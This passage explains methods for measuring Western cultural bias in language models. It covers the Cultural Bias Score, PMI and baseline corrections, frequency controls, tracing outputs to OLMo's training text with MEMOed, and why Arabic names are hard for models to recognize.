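*Camellia* includes an English translation of every sentence and entity. On grounded sentences, the CBS in English was between 40% and 70%, clearly higher than in the Asian languages. Testing only in English would therefore overstate the Western lean that a user sees in Korean. Naous and colleagues think the English scores are higher because the models have seen too little English text that mentions the Asian entities.

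To support a claim about what local users see, the sentences should come from native speakers. Translations are useful for comparing languages because the content stays the same, so *Camellia* uses one set of sentences, translated through English, for its four Indian languages. Translated sentences may keep some English phrasing, which might itself encourage Western completions, although the pronoun test in Arabic suggests that any such effect is small.

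A CBS is harder to compute for closed models. Naous and colleagues could compute one for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities, but not for GPT-4. One alternative is to collect many completions and count the entities in them, which works for common answers but not for rare ones. If one dish has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 2,000, a thousand completions will contain each of them about once or not at all.

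A tester can also show the model both entities and ask it to choose. Models often favour an option because of its position, so the order has to vary. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigns opposed values, such as traditional and secular ones, to options A and B and compares the probabilities of the two letters. With a closed model, a tester can repeat the question in both orders and count the letters the model chooses. The format affects the measured preference, so a forced-choice score should not appear in the same column as a CBS.

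### What score would be fair

In grounded sentences, the target is for the model to give the Western entity the higher probability in 0% of pairs. If a writer names the Arab city they live in, no American town can be correct, so ranking one higher is an error. This target applies only if the sentence excludes Western entities. "Today I made" doesn't exclude pasta unless the rest of the sentence does, because people in Cairo cook pasta too. A tester can check a sentence by having native speakers fill in the blank. If 4% of their answers are Western, the model's target should be no lower than 4%.

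For neutral sentences, Lee and colleagues use a target of 50%, meaning that the model favors neither culture more often. This target is hard to defend as a general standard. In one neutral Chinese sentence in *Camellia*, a parent says that their daughter, whose name is missing, is ten months older than her cousin. Most people who would write this in Chinese have a daughter with a Chinese name. A model that assigned equal probability to Valentina and Weili would score 50%, but its probabilities would be badly wrong for Chinese families.

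Before retraining, Llama 3.1 8B had a CBS of 19.7% on neutral Vietnamese sentences, so it preferred the Vietnamese entity about four times in five. Training by Lee and colleagues raised the score to 36.0%. This counts as an improvement under their 50% target, but probably few Vietnamese users would have wanted it.

Naous and colleagues more cautiously say that the right default depends on the users, and that Arabic speakers living outside the Arab world may prefer the culture of the place where they live. A more defensible target would be the share of Western entities among those native writers use in similar sentences, though this would still vary with the writers and the topic.

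A score near 50% can also come from a model that barely knows the language. *AmchiBias* (2026), which tests models in English and Konkani for stereotypes about communities in the Indian state of Goa, therefore also checks whether the model gives meaningful sentences a higher probability than meaningless ones. If that result is near 50% too, the model can't tell sense from nonsense, and its bias score is no evidence of fairness. CAMeL has no such check, so some of its scores near 50% may reflect a model's weak Arabic.

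### From dishes to ideals

The same method can compare values if the two phrases express opposed ideals. Take personal independence and duty to family:

- A grown daughter should put her own plans before her parents' wishes.
- A grown daughter should put her parents' wishes before her own plans.

The two sentences contain the same words in a different order, so neither has an advantage from length or single-word frequency. They are identical through "put her", so only the rest needs scoring. Suppose the log-probability of the rest is −12.1 for the independence sentence and −11.4 for the duty sentence. The difference of 0.7 makes the duty sentence about twice as probable. Over a few hundred such pairs, the share in which the independence sentence is more probable is the equivalent of the CBS.

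Even this pair is not perfectly matched. "Put her own" may be a common string of words whatever comes next, which would raise the first sentence's probability. Replacing "should" with "should never" checks for this by swapping the values, after which the sentence that mentions her own plans first expresses duty. A model that leans towards duty should then favour the other ending, so if the same ending is more probable both times, the wording is probably responsible.

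Another solution is to score only the words that both versions share. CrowS-Pairs, an older collection of sentence pairs for testing stereotypes, works this way. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) gives the example "Women don't know how to drive", paired with the same statement about men. The score leaves out "women" and "men", so it doesn't matter which word is more common. To test values, a tester could add "Everyone admired her for it" after each sentence about the daughter's choice and compare the probability of that remark alone. This also comes closer to measuring approval, because a high probability for the original sentence means only that such a sentence is likely to occur, perhaps in an essay that goes on to attack it.

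Good pairs are hard to write even for stereotypes. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* cites an earlier review that found only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs samples it examined admissible. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that one sentence in a pair may simply be more fluent than the other. *BanStereoSet* (2024), which adapts a similar collection to Bangla, had to correct 58 sentences that compared unrelated groups or attributes and 35 that were awkwardly phrased. Pairs that compare values are harder still, because the difference usually takes a whole clause to express, and the two clauses must be equally strong and sympathetic. For example, comparing "follow her dreams" with "obey her parents" would measure the effect of the verbs rather than a preference between the values.

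Values are also harder to label by culture than foods are. Native speakers can agree that dosa is Indian, but independence isn't Western in the same way, and many Americans put their parents first. The pairs can show which ideal a model gives a higher probability, but to call that ideal Western, a tester needs survey evidence that Western populations favour it more than others do.

Using longer texts is one way to avoid the problem of matching single clauses. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs that expressed opposed values, such as individualism and its opposite, with instructions to keep the content and length the same. Models then chose between the two versions in 600 pairs, so the test does not require access to their probabilities. The disadvantage is that GPT-4o may have made one version more persuasive than the other.

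The language of the pairs also matters. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured individualism in models' answers to prompts that named the user's country. Switching from English to the local language made Claude's answers less individualist and Gemini's more so. A preference for independence in English pairs may therefore be weaker or stronger in Hindi pairs, depending on the model.

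## Correcting for how common each phrase is

A phrase may be probable in a sentence because it suits that sentence or because it is common everywhere. The Cultural Bias Score mixes the two. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) separates them. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable a phrase is in a given context than in general:

PMI(phrase, context) = log [*P*(phrase | context) ÷ *P*(phrase)]

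Rearranging this gives the log-probability that goes into the comparison:

log *P*(phrase | context) = log *P*(phrase) + PMI(phrase, context)

Suppose a tester compares a Western drink with a local one, first in a neutral sentence, which stands in for "in general", and then in a sentence set in an Arab city. The probabilities are made up:

| | Western drink | Local drink | Odds, Western to local |
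|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 to 1 |
| Arab setting | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2 to 1 |
| PMI | −1.61 | +0.69 | |

The Arab setting makes the Western drink a fifth as probable and the local drink twice as probable, so the odds shift tenfold towards the local drink, but the Western drink is still more probable. For this pair, the CBS is 100% if the tester compares probabilities and 0% if the tester compares PMI.

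At 2-to-1 odds, users will see the Western drink twice as often as the local one if the model draws its answers at random from these probabilities. The model did respond to the setting, which reduced the odds tenfold from its default of 20 to 1 for this pair, but only a shift of more than twentyfold would have put the local drink ahead. These numbers don't identify the cause of the default. The training text might mention the Western drink twenty times as often, or only five times as often, with later training responsible for the rest.

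### Dividing by a neutral context

A model always gives probabilities in some context, so testers estimate *P*(phrase) from a context with as little content as possible. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) used this method to measure gender bias in BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. The researchers recorded the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer", then recorded it again with "programmer" also blanked out. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second measures how strongly BERT associates "he" with the job. The bias score is this value for "he" minus the value for "she". The same calculation for the two drinks gives −1.61 − 0.69 = −2.30, which is the tenfold shift on a log scale.

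After this correction, BERT associated 88.5% of the job titles in a list of well-paid posts more strongly with "he", as well as 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. Since the figure is high for both positive and negative traits, the score probably still includes some general preference for "he" that the double blank did not capture. The result for job titles may therefore only partly reflect a stereotype about good jobs.

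Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give another reason for dividing in *Surface Form Competition*. A model splits its probability among all the ways of writing an answer, so each version of an answer with many synonyms or spellings gets a smaller share. They report that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the first option reads "U.S. of A." The names of many local dishes have this problem in English. Writers also spell koshari as koshary or kushari, but they nearly always spell lasagne in one of two ways.

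The baseline is the probability of the answer after a short lead-in such as "because". Probabilities without any lead-in varied wildly. On the largest GPT-3 model, the corrected score was the best or joint best of the methods compared on 62.5% of the datasets. But on a set of easy school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many correct answers there were stock phrases, so being common was evidence of being right. Similarly, if people in Cairo often eat pasta, a correction that removes the advantage of common dishes also removes a reason to expect pasta.

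Holtzman and colleagues also show that scoring only the shared words, as CrowS-Pairs does, makes the baseline unnecessary. PMI is symmetric, so a tester can put the varying phrase first and score the shared words that follow. In their example, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 when given as reasons after the statement that a bar closed. When the reasons came first, the statement scored about −12 after either one. A tester comparing dishes could score "is what my grandmother in Cairo makes on Fridays" after "Koshari" and after "Lasagne".

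*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) applies the correction to classification. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a topic had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the topic's name was in Google's Ngrams collection. To correct this kind of bias, the paper replaces the input with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and divides each label's original probability by the one it gets for the meaningless input. In one sentiment test, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. If it rated a real review 60% positive, the corrected scores would be 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the label would change to negative.

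### When the neutral context is not neutral

"N/A" can itself bias a model's answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a model judging whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two match, and the model leans towards yes. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the overall performance of the open model GPT-J.

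In cultural tests, the language of the prompt is a cue to the culture. A good model will make local drinks more probable in any Arabic sentence, even one that names no country. Dividing by a baseline probability from such a sentence removes that adjustment from the score, so the model looks less responsive to culture than it is. An English baseline avoids this but changes the tokens and often the spelling.

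Lee and colleagues take their baseline from an empty context. The model sees only the marker for the start of a text, so the baseline is the probability that a text begins with the entity's name. That may suit cities, which often open news reports, better than dishes. The researchers score each entity as

*s* = log *P*(entity | context) − α log *P*(entity)

where α sets the strength of the correction, from 0 for none to 1 for full. In the drinks example, the two drinks tie at an α of about 0.23, so even a quarter of the full correction reverses the result.

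All of their evaluations use full correction, so the 43% average CBS in sentences with a local cue means that in 43% of pairs, the cue changed the probabilities in favour of the Western entity relative to the baseline. A general abundance of Western text cannot explain this by itself, because the correction removes its effect. Some of the 43% may be noise, though, since random errors in the baseline push the score towards 50%.

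The fully corrected score is much less informative for sentences without a cue. Lee and colleagues note that log-probabilities in these sentences stay close to the baseline, and they use an α of only 0.3 when training on them. Subtracting the whole baseline leaves mostly small differences, so even a model with a strong Western default could easily score near 50%.

PMI removes any lean that is the same in both contexts, whatever its cause. If later training made every Western drink three times as probable in all contexts, the factor of three would appear in both probabilities and cancel. A PMI-corrected test can therefore show whether a model responds to a cue, but it cannot detect a constant preference for Western culture.

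Scores also depend on the source of the baseline. After retraining Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues compared scores using the original model's baseline with those using the retrained model's. Averaged over ten languages, the CBS in sentences with a cue changed only from 24.9% to 22.5%, but in neutral Vietnamese sentences the average distance from 50% grew from 6.4 to 16.3 points. It is therefore worth computing the score with several neutral contexts and reporting the range.

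A baseline can also come from word counts. A score called SLOR takes the model's log-probability for a sentence, subtracts the log-probability the sentence would have if each word appeared independently at its corpus frequency, and divides by the sentence's length. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) illustrates its purpose with two equally fluent sentences, one mentioning France and the other Tuvalu. The one with France would probably have the higher raw score just because writers mention France more often. An important advantage of word counts over a model's own baseline is that they don't include any lean that arose in later training, so subtracting them leaves that lean in the score.

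However, subtracting the full word frequency may correct too much. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), SLOR best matched people's ratings of sentences for older networks, but a score that adjusts only for length did better for later models. This suggests estimating the effect of frequency from the data instead of assuming its size.

### Evidence that frequency affects the scores

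*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) documents this problem in word embeddings, an older language technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. A popular bias score compares how close a word lies to "he", "man" and similar words with how close it lies to "she", "woman" and similar words. The researchers shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, which kept every word's frequency but destroyed its context. Common words still scored as male-biased. Shuffling had removed any stereotypes from the text, so the bias came from frequency alone. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the text and "she" 3.5 million times.

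A PMI-based score showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it was noisy for rare words. For first names, *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Wolfe and Caliskan as evidence that a name's frequency can affect a model's bias, so it compares the most and least frequent names.

Later work found part of the mechanism. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) identifies a set of fixed numbers near a model's output that push its predictions towards the word frequencies in the corpus. Removing them makes rare words more probable. The effect was weaker in larger models.

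Frequency still matters in newer models, but how much depends on the task. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept factual questions and their correct answers fixed and varied the popularity of the wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 67.3% of the time when the correct answer was the most popular option and 58.7% when it was the least popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 64.6% to 55.4%, but Llama 3 8B did about equally well in both cases, at 44.9% and 45.5%. The paper also reports a strong correlation between choosing a popular option and being wrong when the correct answer is the least popular. This correlation largely follows from the test's design, because every wrong option is then more popular than the right one.

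Further training does not necessarily reduce models' reliance on word frequency. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another. Models did worse when word frequency favored the wrong answer, and models given extra training on the task relied on frequency more than standard models did.

Two studies of names come closer to measuring cultural preference. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) had six models choose between American first names about 300,000 times. The models preferred popular names and names associated with white people. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. The researchers balanced the pairs to isolate age and gender, so some of the effect of race may still be due to popularity.

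*Characterizing Bias* (2025) compared how often models chose each of 352 names from mainland China and Taiwan with how often that name appears in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Most models showed no significant relationship. This is evidence against frequency alone explaining the regional bias the study found, but it doesn't rule that out. A real relationship could be too weak to detect with 352 names, and Common Crawl may differ from the text the models were trained on.

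### Comparing items that are equally common

The most direct way to control for frequency is to pair Western and local entities that occur about equally often. In grammar testing, *FreqBLiMP* (2026) builds the same types of sentence pair several times, each time with words from a different frequency range. A cultural test could similarly sort dishes into frequency bands and compare only dishes in the same band. Testers should also match token counts, because models usually split rare names into more tokens. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examines token length as a separate influence on first-name bias.

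Matching discards every entity without a partner. A regression can use them all by estimating how the gap in probability grows with the gap in frequency. For each pair of dishes in each sentence, the tester fits

*D* = β₀ + β₁*F* + β₂*C* + *u* + *v* + *w* + error

*D* is the log-probability of the Western dish minus that of the local dish. *F* is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their corpus frequencies, Western to local, so it is 0 if the dishes are equally common and 2 if the Western dish is 100 times as common. *C* is 1 if the sentence contains an Arab cue and 0 if it doesn't. The terms *u*, *v* and *w* are random effects for the Western dish, the local dish and the sentence.

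This invented dataset has six pairs, each in a neutral sentence and in one with a cue:

| Pair | Western dish is more common by | *F* | *D*, neutral sentence | *D*, Arab cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equally common | 0 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 3 times | 0.5 | 1.05 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 10 times | 1 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 10 times | 1 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 32 times | 1.5 | 2.55 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 100 times | 2 | 3.60 | 2.50 |

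Without the random effects, the fit gives β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = −1.0.

The first coefficient, β₀, is the Western lean that remains when two dishes are equally common and the sentence has no cue, so it bears on whether the model has a preference beyond frequency. Since *D* is on a log scale, a value of 0.5 means the Western dish is about 1.6 times as probable. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six pairs. Based on the neutral sentences alone, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.97, or from almost no lean to a factor of 2.6.

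The frequency coefficient, β₁, means that the odds of the Western dish rise by a factor of about 4.5 for every tenfold increase in its relative frequency. If the model reproduced the corpus counts, the odds would rise tenfold, so β₁ would be 2.3 and β₀ would be 0.

Based on the cue coefficient, β₂, an Arab cue divides the Western dish's odds by about 2.7. That is enough to put the Arab dish ahead when the two dishes are equally common, but not in most of the other pairs. With the cue, the Western dish is still ahead in four of the six pairs, a CBS of 67%. After a PMI correction with the neutral sentence as the baseline, the CBS would be 0%, because the cue lowers *D* in every pair. The corrected score would therefore miss the lean toward Western dishes that β₀ measures.

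A real test needs the random effects because its pairs share dishes. Thirty Western and thirty local dishes make 900 pairs from only 60 dishes. One oddly probable dish affects 30 pairs, so a regression that treats all 900 as independent will produce standard errors that are far too small. Random effects give each dish and each sentence its own offset and estimate how widely the offsets vary. If the standard deviation for dishes were 0.8, a dish would typically be about 2.2 times more or less probable than its frequency predicts. A β₀ of 0.5 from a handful of dishes could then easily be due to which ones the tester happened to pick.

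Other properties of a pair can also interfere. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) studies how models decide which of two things has the larger value, such as which city has more people. It separates the effect of popularity from the effects of the order of the names in the prompt, the words that tend to occur near each name, and the model's own knowledge of the numbers. The paper notes that its design guards only against cues that the researchers measured, and the same is true of the regression here.

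### Noisy counts and famous dishes

Errors in the counts make a preference look larger than it is. Suppose the tester had only estimates of the six values of *F*, and half the variation in those estimates were random error. The estimated β₁ would on average fall by half, to 0.75. The average *D* in the neutral sentences would still be 2.0 and the average *F* would still be 1, so β₀ would rise to 2.0 − 0.75 = 1.25. The Western dish would then seem 3.5 times as probable at equal frequency, instead of 1.6 times, although the model is the same. A positive β₀ is therefore weak evidence of a preference unless the counts are accurate.

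Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for frequency in training text, can be a poor measure of it. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of the published training text for OLMo, a family of language models. The correlation between these counts and page views was 0.76 overall but only 0.10 among the rarest entities, so page views would hardly control for frequency in that group. The overall figure also overstates the match, because the sample includes only the 200 most and 200 least frequent entities of each type.

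The researchers also asked the models which of two entities was more popular. The larger model's rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with the counts, but only 0.31 among the rarest entities. Many local dishes, towns and clubs are probably this rare.

Matching has a similar weakness. A local dish may appear to be as common as lasagne only because its name has another meaning, which inflates the count. Inflated counts also matter when interpreting results by frequency, such as the finding in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) that, in Arabic, models had the highest CBS for the most frequent Arab entities.

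Even with perfect counts, matching phrases by frequency changes what the tester measures. The Middle Eastern foods that appear in English text as often as well-known Western ones are likely to be those that became famous abroad, such as hummus. A model may treat hummus and lasagne alike and still never suggest an ordinary Egyptian dinner. The tester could instead match ordinary local dishes with obscure Western ones, but would learn little about how the model treats popular Western foods such as pizza. The report of a matched test should list the entities that matching excluded.

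### Direct and total effects

Frequency also differs from an ordinary nuisance variable because it may be one of the ways a country's wealth affects the output. People in rich countries publish more text, so their dishes appear more often and the model assigns them a higher probability. Controlling for frequency blocks this path. The regression then estimates the direct effect of a dish being Western, which excludes the part that runs through frequency, rather than the total effect, which includes every path.

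In the invented data, the Western dish in a neutral sentence has a log probability 2.0 higher on average, making it about 7.4 times as probable. It is also ten times as common in the corpus on average, which accounts for 1.5 of the 2.0, or a factor of 4.5. The remaining 0.5 is the direct effect, a factor of 1.6. A user in Cairo who asks for a dinner idea is exposed to the full factor of 7.4, so reporting only 1.6 as the model's Western bias would badly understate the effect on that user. But if a report gave only the 7.4, readers wouldn't see that most of the gap is associated with the make-up of the corpus. Qi and colleagues attempt a similar split for whole countries, using a mediation test with internet statistics.

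The split is valid only if nothing else influences both the frequency of a dish and its probability in the output, which is a strong assumption. Restaurants all over the world sell pizza, which leads people to write about it and may also lead the people who rate a model's answers to approve of it. Comparing equally common dishes can even create new differences, because it can match an ordinary Western dish with an exceptional local one. A dish from a poor country that is written about as much as lasagne is probably unusual in some way, such as being popular with tourists, and this may affect how the model uses it.

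The regression also can't predict what would happen if a developer balanced the training text, because the slope describes differences between dishes in one model. A model trained on different text might have a different slope, and adding Arabic recipes would change both how often dishes appear and the contexts they appear in.

### Does frequency excuse the skew?

Researchers disagree on whether a lean that comes entirely from frequency should count as a preference or a bias.

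One argument against counting differences in frequency as preference is that a score should measure how a model treats a group, regardless of how often people mention the group. Valentini and colleagues take this view of stereotypes, and their shuffled Wikipedia supports it strongly, since a score that finds bias in random text is clearly measuring something else. A model that reproduces the proportions of its text is also doing what pretraining rewards, and "preference" suggests something more. Some differences in frequency also reflect real life. *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of bias in medical text, points out that many diseases are not equally common in men and women, so a significant difference between the sexes need not be an unintended bias, even after adjusting for the baseline. Likewise, if people in Cairo drink more cola than hibiscus tea, a model should probably give cola a higher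 probability there.

By contrast, a difference due only to phrase frequency counts fully as bias under the equal-shares standard of Arora and colleagues. Valentini and colleagues partly agree. They call the gap between mentions of men and women "a type of bias in itself", which a researcher can measure by counting words.

Phrase frequencies are weak evidence of what is common in real life, because text is a poor record of what people do. Holtzman and colleagues note that language models learn what people are likely to write, especially on websites that are easy to collect. People who eat the same breakfast every day seldom write about it, and those who write in a language with few websites leave even less of a record. Developers also affect the frequencies by choosing which text to collect and what to filter out.

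Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. If the claim is only about what a model tends to produce, a preference caused entirely by phrase frequency counts. A developer deciding whether a product serves people in Cairo should look at the total effect, because a poor result is still a problem when frequency explains it. The claim that a model favours Western things beyond their share of the text is much stronger. It requires a preference that persists when the phrases are equally common, and frequency counts accurate enough that errors in them could not have produced it.

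## Tracing the output to the training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, so researchers can count how often a term appears in it instead of estimating the frequency from another corpus. For example, they can find every document that mentions biryani near the word "Indian" and compare those documents with the model's output.

Searching trillions of tokens requires an index. Many researchers use infini-gram, a search engine built on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "biryani" are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them in milliseconds by finding only the first and the last.

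### Following one dish through MEMOed

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) introduces MEMOed, a method for finding out whether a model links a dish or garment to a culture because its training text does. The researchers applied it to OLMo-7B and its training text, Dolma. OLMo-7B is a base model, so instruction tuning cannot have affected the results.

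The researchers gave the model the opening "My neighbor is Indian. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" and had it finish the sentence 100 times. They did the same with "she" and "my neighbor" in place of "he", which made 300 completions, and repeated this for 109 other cultures, nearly all of them countries. For clothing, the sentence was about what the neighbor was probably wearing. A second model, Llama 3 70B, then extracted the dishes and garments from the completions.

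Biryani was one of the dishes. The next step is to find the documents that link it to India. It isn't enough for both words to occur somewhere in a document, since a long guide to London restaurants might mention India once and biryani fifty pages later. Li and colleagues therefore compute a document signal-to-noise ratio:

*d*SNR = log₂ [mentions of the culture ÷ (mentions of all other cultures + ε)]

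Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A document supports the link between biryani and India in either of these cases:

- The ratio is at least 0, which means that India comes up at least as often as all other cultures combined, and "biryani" occurs within 2,048 tokens of "India" or "Indian". That is the longest stretch of text OLMo-7B processes at once in training.
- The ratio is between −1 and 0, which means that India comes up at least half as often as all other cultures combined, and the two words are no more than two sentences apart.

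If an article mentions India four times and Pakistan three times, the ratio is 0.42 for India and −0.42 for Pakistan, so the article can support both links. If it mentioned India eight times instead, the ratio for Pakistan would fall to −1.42, and the article would not count for Pakistan even if it contained the words "Pakistani biryani". The rule works against any country that writers usually mention alongside a larger neighbour.

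The contribution score is the share of a dish's documents that support the link:

*C* = documents that support the link ÷ all documents that mention the dish

Suppose the model generated biryani for 20 cultures, and the scores are 0.40 for India, 0.06 for Pakistan and 0.01 for each of the others. The mean is 0.032 and the standard deviation is 0.085. A z-score is how many standard deviations a value is above the mean, so India's is (0.40 − 0.032) ÷ 0.085 = 4.3 and Pakistan's is 0.3. Li and colleagues call a link memorized if its z-score is at least 2.6, so biryani is memorized for India but not for Pakistan.

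The real data gave the same result. Biryani was memorized for India, and MEMOed classified its appearance in answers about Pakistanis as a transfer from India, although biryani is an everyday dish in Pakistan.

Among *n* cultures, no z-score can exceed √(*n* − 1), which is 2.45 for seven cultures and below the threshold. A dish that the model generated for six or seven cultures therefore can't be classified as memorized for any of them, whatever the documents contain. (For five or fewer, Li and colleagues instead take the culture with the highest contribution score, provided it is at least 1/110.) The threshold can also exclude dishes that several cultures share. If the model generated a dish for 20 cultures and three neighbouring countries tied for the highest score, their z-scores could not exceed 2.38. The label for a single dish is thus weak evidence about what the model learned, especially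 in regions where neighbours cook much the same food.

### What the training text explains

Of the 2,370 different food items in the completions, 46% were memorized for at least one culture. For the 1,002 clothing items, the figure was 26%. Li and colleagues describe three other kinds of link:

- **Diffuse association.** The model generates the item for at least half of all cultures, but the text doesn't tie it to any of them. "T-shirt" is an example, as are "chicken" and "rice".
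- **Cross-culture generalization.** The item is memorized for one culture and the model gives it to another, such as a kimono to a Korean neighbour.
- **Weak association.** The item is a vaguer version of something memorized, such as "robe" for "kimono". To find these, the researchers had an instruction-tuned OLMo define each memorized item and looked for leftover items whose words matched the definitions. They also included combinations of diffuse items, such as "rice with meat".

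The 46% counts each item once, however often the model produced it, so it is easy to misread. Only 98 food items were diffuse, but they made up 79% of the food answers, while memorized items made up about 4%. For clothing, diffuse items made up 91% of the answers and memorized items under 1%. The model mostly suggested the same few things to everyone, but memorized dishes made up about 42% of the answers for Mexico and almost 30% for India.

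Frequency in the training text went with most of these patterns. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1:

| What Li and colleagues compared | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention a culture, and the number of items memorized for it | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Frequency of a diffuse item, and the number of cultures it was generated for | 0.52 | 0.55 |
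| Food or clothing documents about a culture, and how often its items went to other cultures | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Food or clothing documents about a culture, and the share of its answers with another culture's items | −0.52 | −0.10 |
| Memorized items, and weak associations derived from them | −0.03 | 0.17 |

The correlations in the top row are partly built into the method. A culture that appears in many documents will appear near a given dish more often, which raises its contribution scores and makes it easier to pass the threshold. The third comparison is more informative, because nothing in the definition forces the model to associate a kimono with a Korean person. But the researchers did not change the training text and retrain the model, so they can't show that frequency caused the transfer.

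The results held up fairly well in Li and colleagues' checks. Lowering the threshold to 2 barely changed the correlations in the top row. A newer version of OLMo-7B, with a different edition of Dolma, gave correlations of 0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing. But that check covered only ten cultures, which the researchers had picked from the two ends of the range, and picking extremes tends to inflate a correlation. How far the findings apply to models outside the OLMo family is unknown.

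Diffuse items matter most to a tester looking for Western preference, and MEMOed is least informative about them. Jeans and T-shirts came from the West, but people wear them everywhere, so the training text does not link them to one country and the method treats them as neutral. Nearly 96% of the clothing answers for Americans were diffuse items, although the United States is among the countries the text mentions most often. Clothing that the text did tie to the United States seldom appeared in answers for other cultures. Li and colleagues looked more closely at ten cultures whose answers borrowed a lot. Six of them borrowed mainly from the United States, but American items made up 1% or less of the answers for those six. By comparison, Iranian items made up 6% of the answers for Saudis.

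Whether these results show a Western lean therefore depends on how the tester labels a T-shirt. Labels based on origin can also overstate the bias. The model memorized "business suit" for Japan and "western style bridal gown" for India because the training text connects these clothes with those countries. A tester who counted every suit as a Western answer would record a bias even though the model had followed its training documents about Japan.

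Every prompt also named a culture, so MEMOed can show what a model substitutes when it can produce little about Yemen, but not which country it defaults to when the user names none.

### Why some common names are hard to recognize

MEMOed matches strings of letters, which works tolerably well for English dish names but would often count the wrong thing in Arabic. Tarek Naous and Wei Xu demonstrate the problem in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, which introduces CAMeL-2, a set of 58,086 Arab and Western entities in both Arabic and English.

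Their main task measures recognition, not preference. A model reads a social media post that mentions an entity indirectly and has to extract its name. One post, for example, describes a sheikh who received a delegation from a certain town. The researchers put Arab and Western entities into the same posts, so only the name changes. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the gap defined as accuracy on Western entities minus accuracy on Arab ones:

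| Entity type | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Gap in Arabic | Gap in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80.7% | 95.6% | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 14.0 | −0.7 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| Men's names | 75.5% | 76.2% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dishes | 84.1% | 84.7% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Places of worship | 82.5% | 83.0% | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | −2.3 | 0.2 |
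| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | −4.5 | −1.4 |

In Arabic, three entity types show a large Western advantage, three show almost none, and two show an Arab advantage. The gap for locations is the most robust, since it also exceeded 10 points in two other models. One of these, AceGPT v2, had extra training on Arabic and did 9 points better on Arab dishes than on Western ones, but still had trouble with Arab towns.

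Naous and Xu used mC4, an open collection of web pages in many languages, as a stand-in for the training text and counted how often each entity occurred in it. Models did poorly on Arab entities that occurred fewer than ten times and best on those that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. Above a million occurrences, accuracy fell again, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

The main reason is that many of these very common strings are also ordinary words. "Makloube", a dish of rice, meat and vegetables served upside down, is also the Arabic word for "flipped". The word for "proposed" is also the name of a place. Arabic has no capital letters to distinguish such names from ordinary words, as English does with "Mark" and "mark". Western names are rarely ambiguous in Arabic because most, like "lasagne", are transliterations with no other meaning.

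To test this explanation, Naous and Xu looked up the 100 most frequent place names in each Arab country in a dictionary to see which had other meanings. The largest models extracted nearly 90% of the names that had no other meaning, but barely 70% of those that did. In countries where most place names were also ordinary words, Llama's accuracy was only 40% to 60%. Its accuracy was highest for the Comoros, whose place names come from Comorian. In English, where the same places have unambiguous names, the problem disappeared. This is strong evidence because the double meanings explain both why the gap is large in Arabic and why it varies between Arab countries.

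A related cause is overlap with other languages written in Arabic script, such as Farsi, Urdu and Pashto. For instance, the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled the same as the Farsi word for "weight". Accuracy fell as an Arab entity's string became more common in these languages, particularly for places and dishes. It fell less for first names, possibly because speakers of those languages use many of the same ones.

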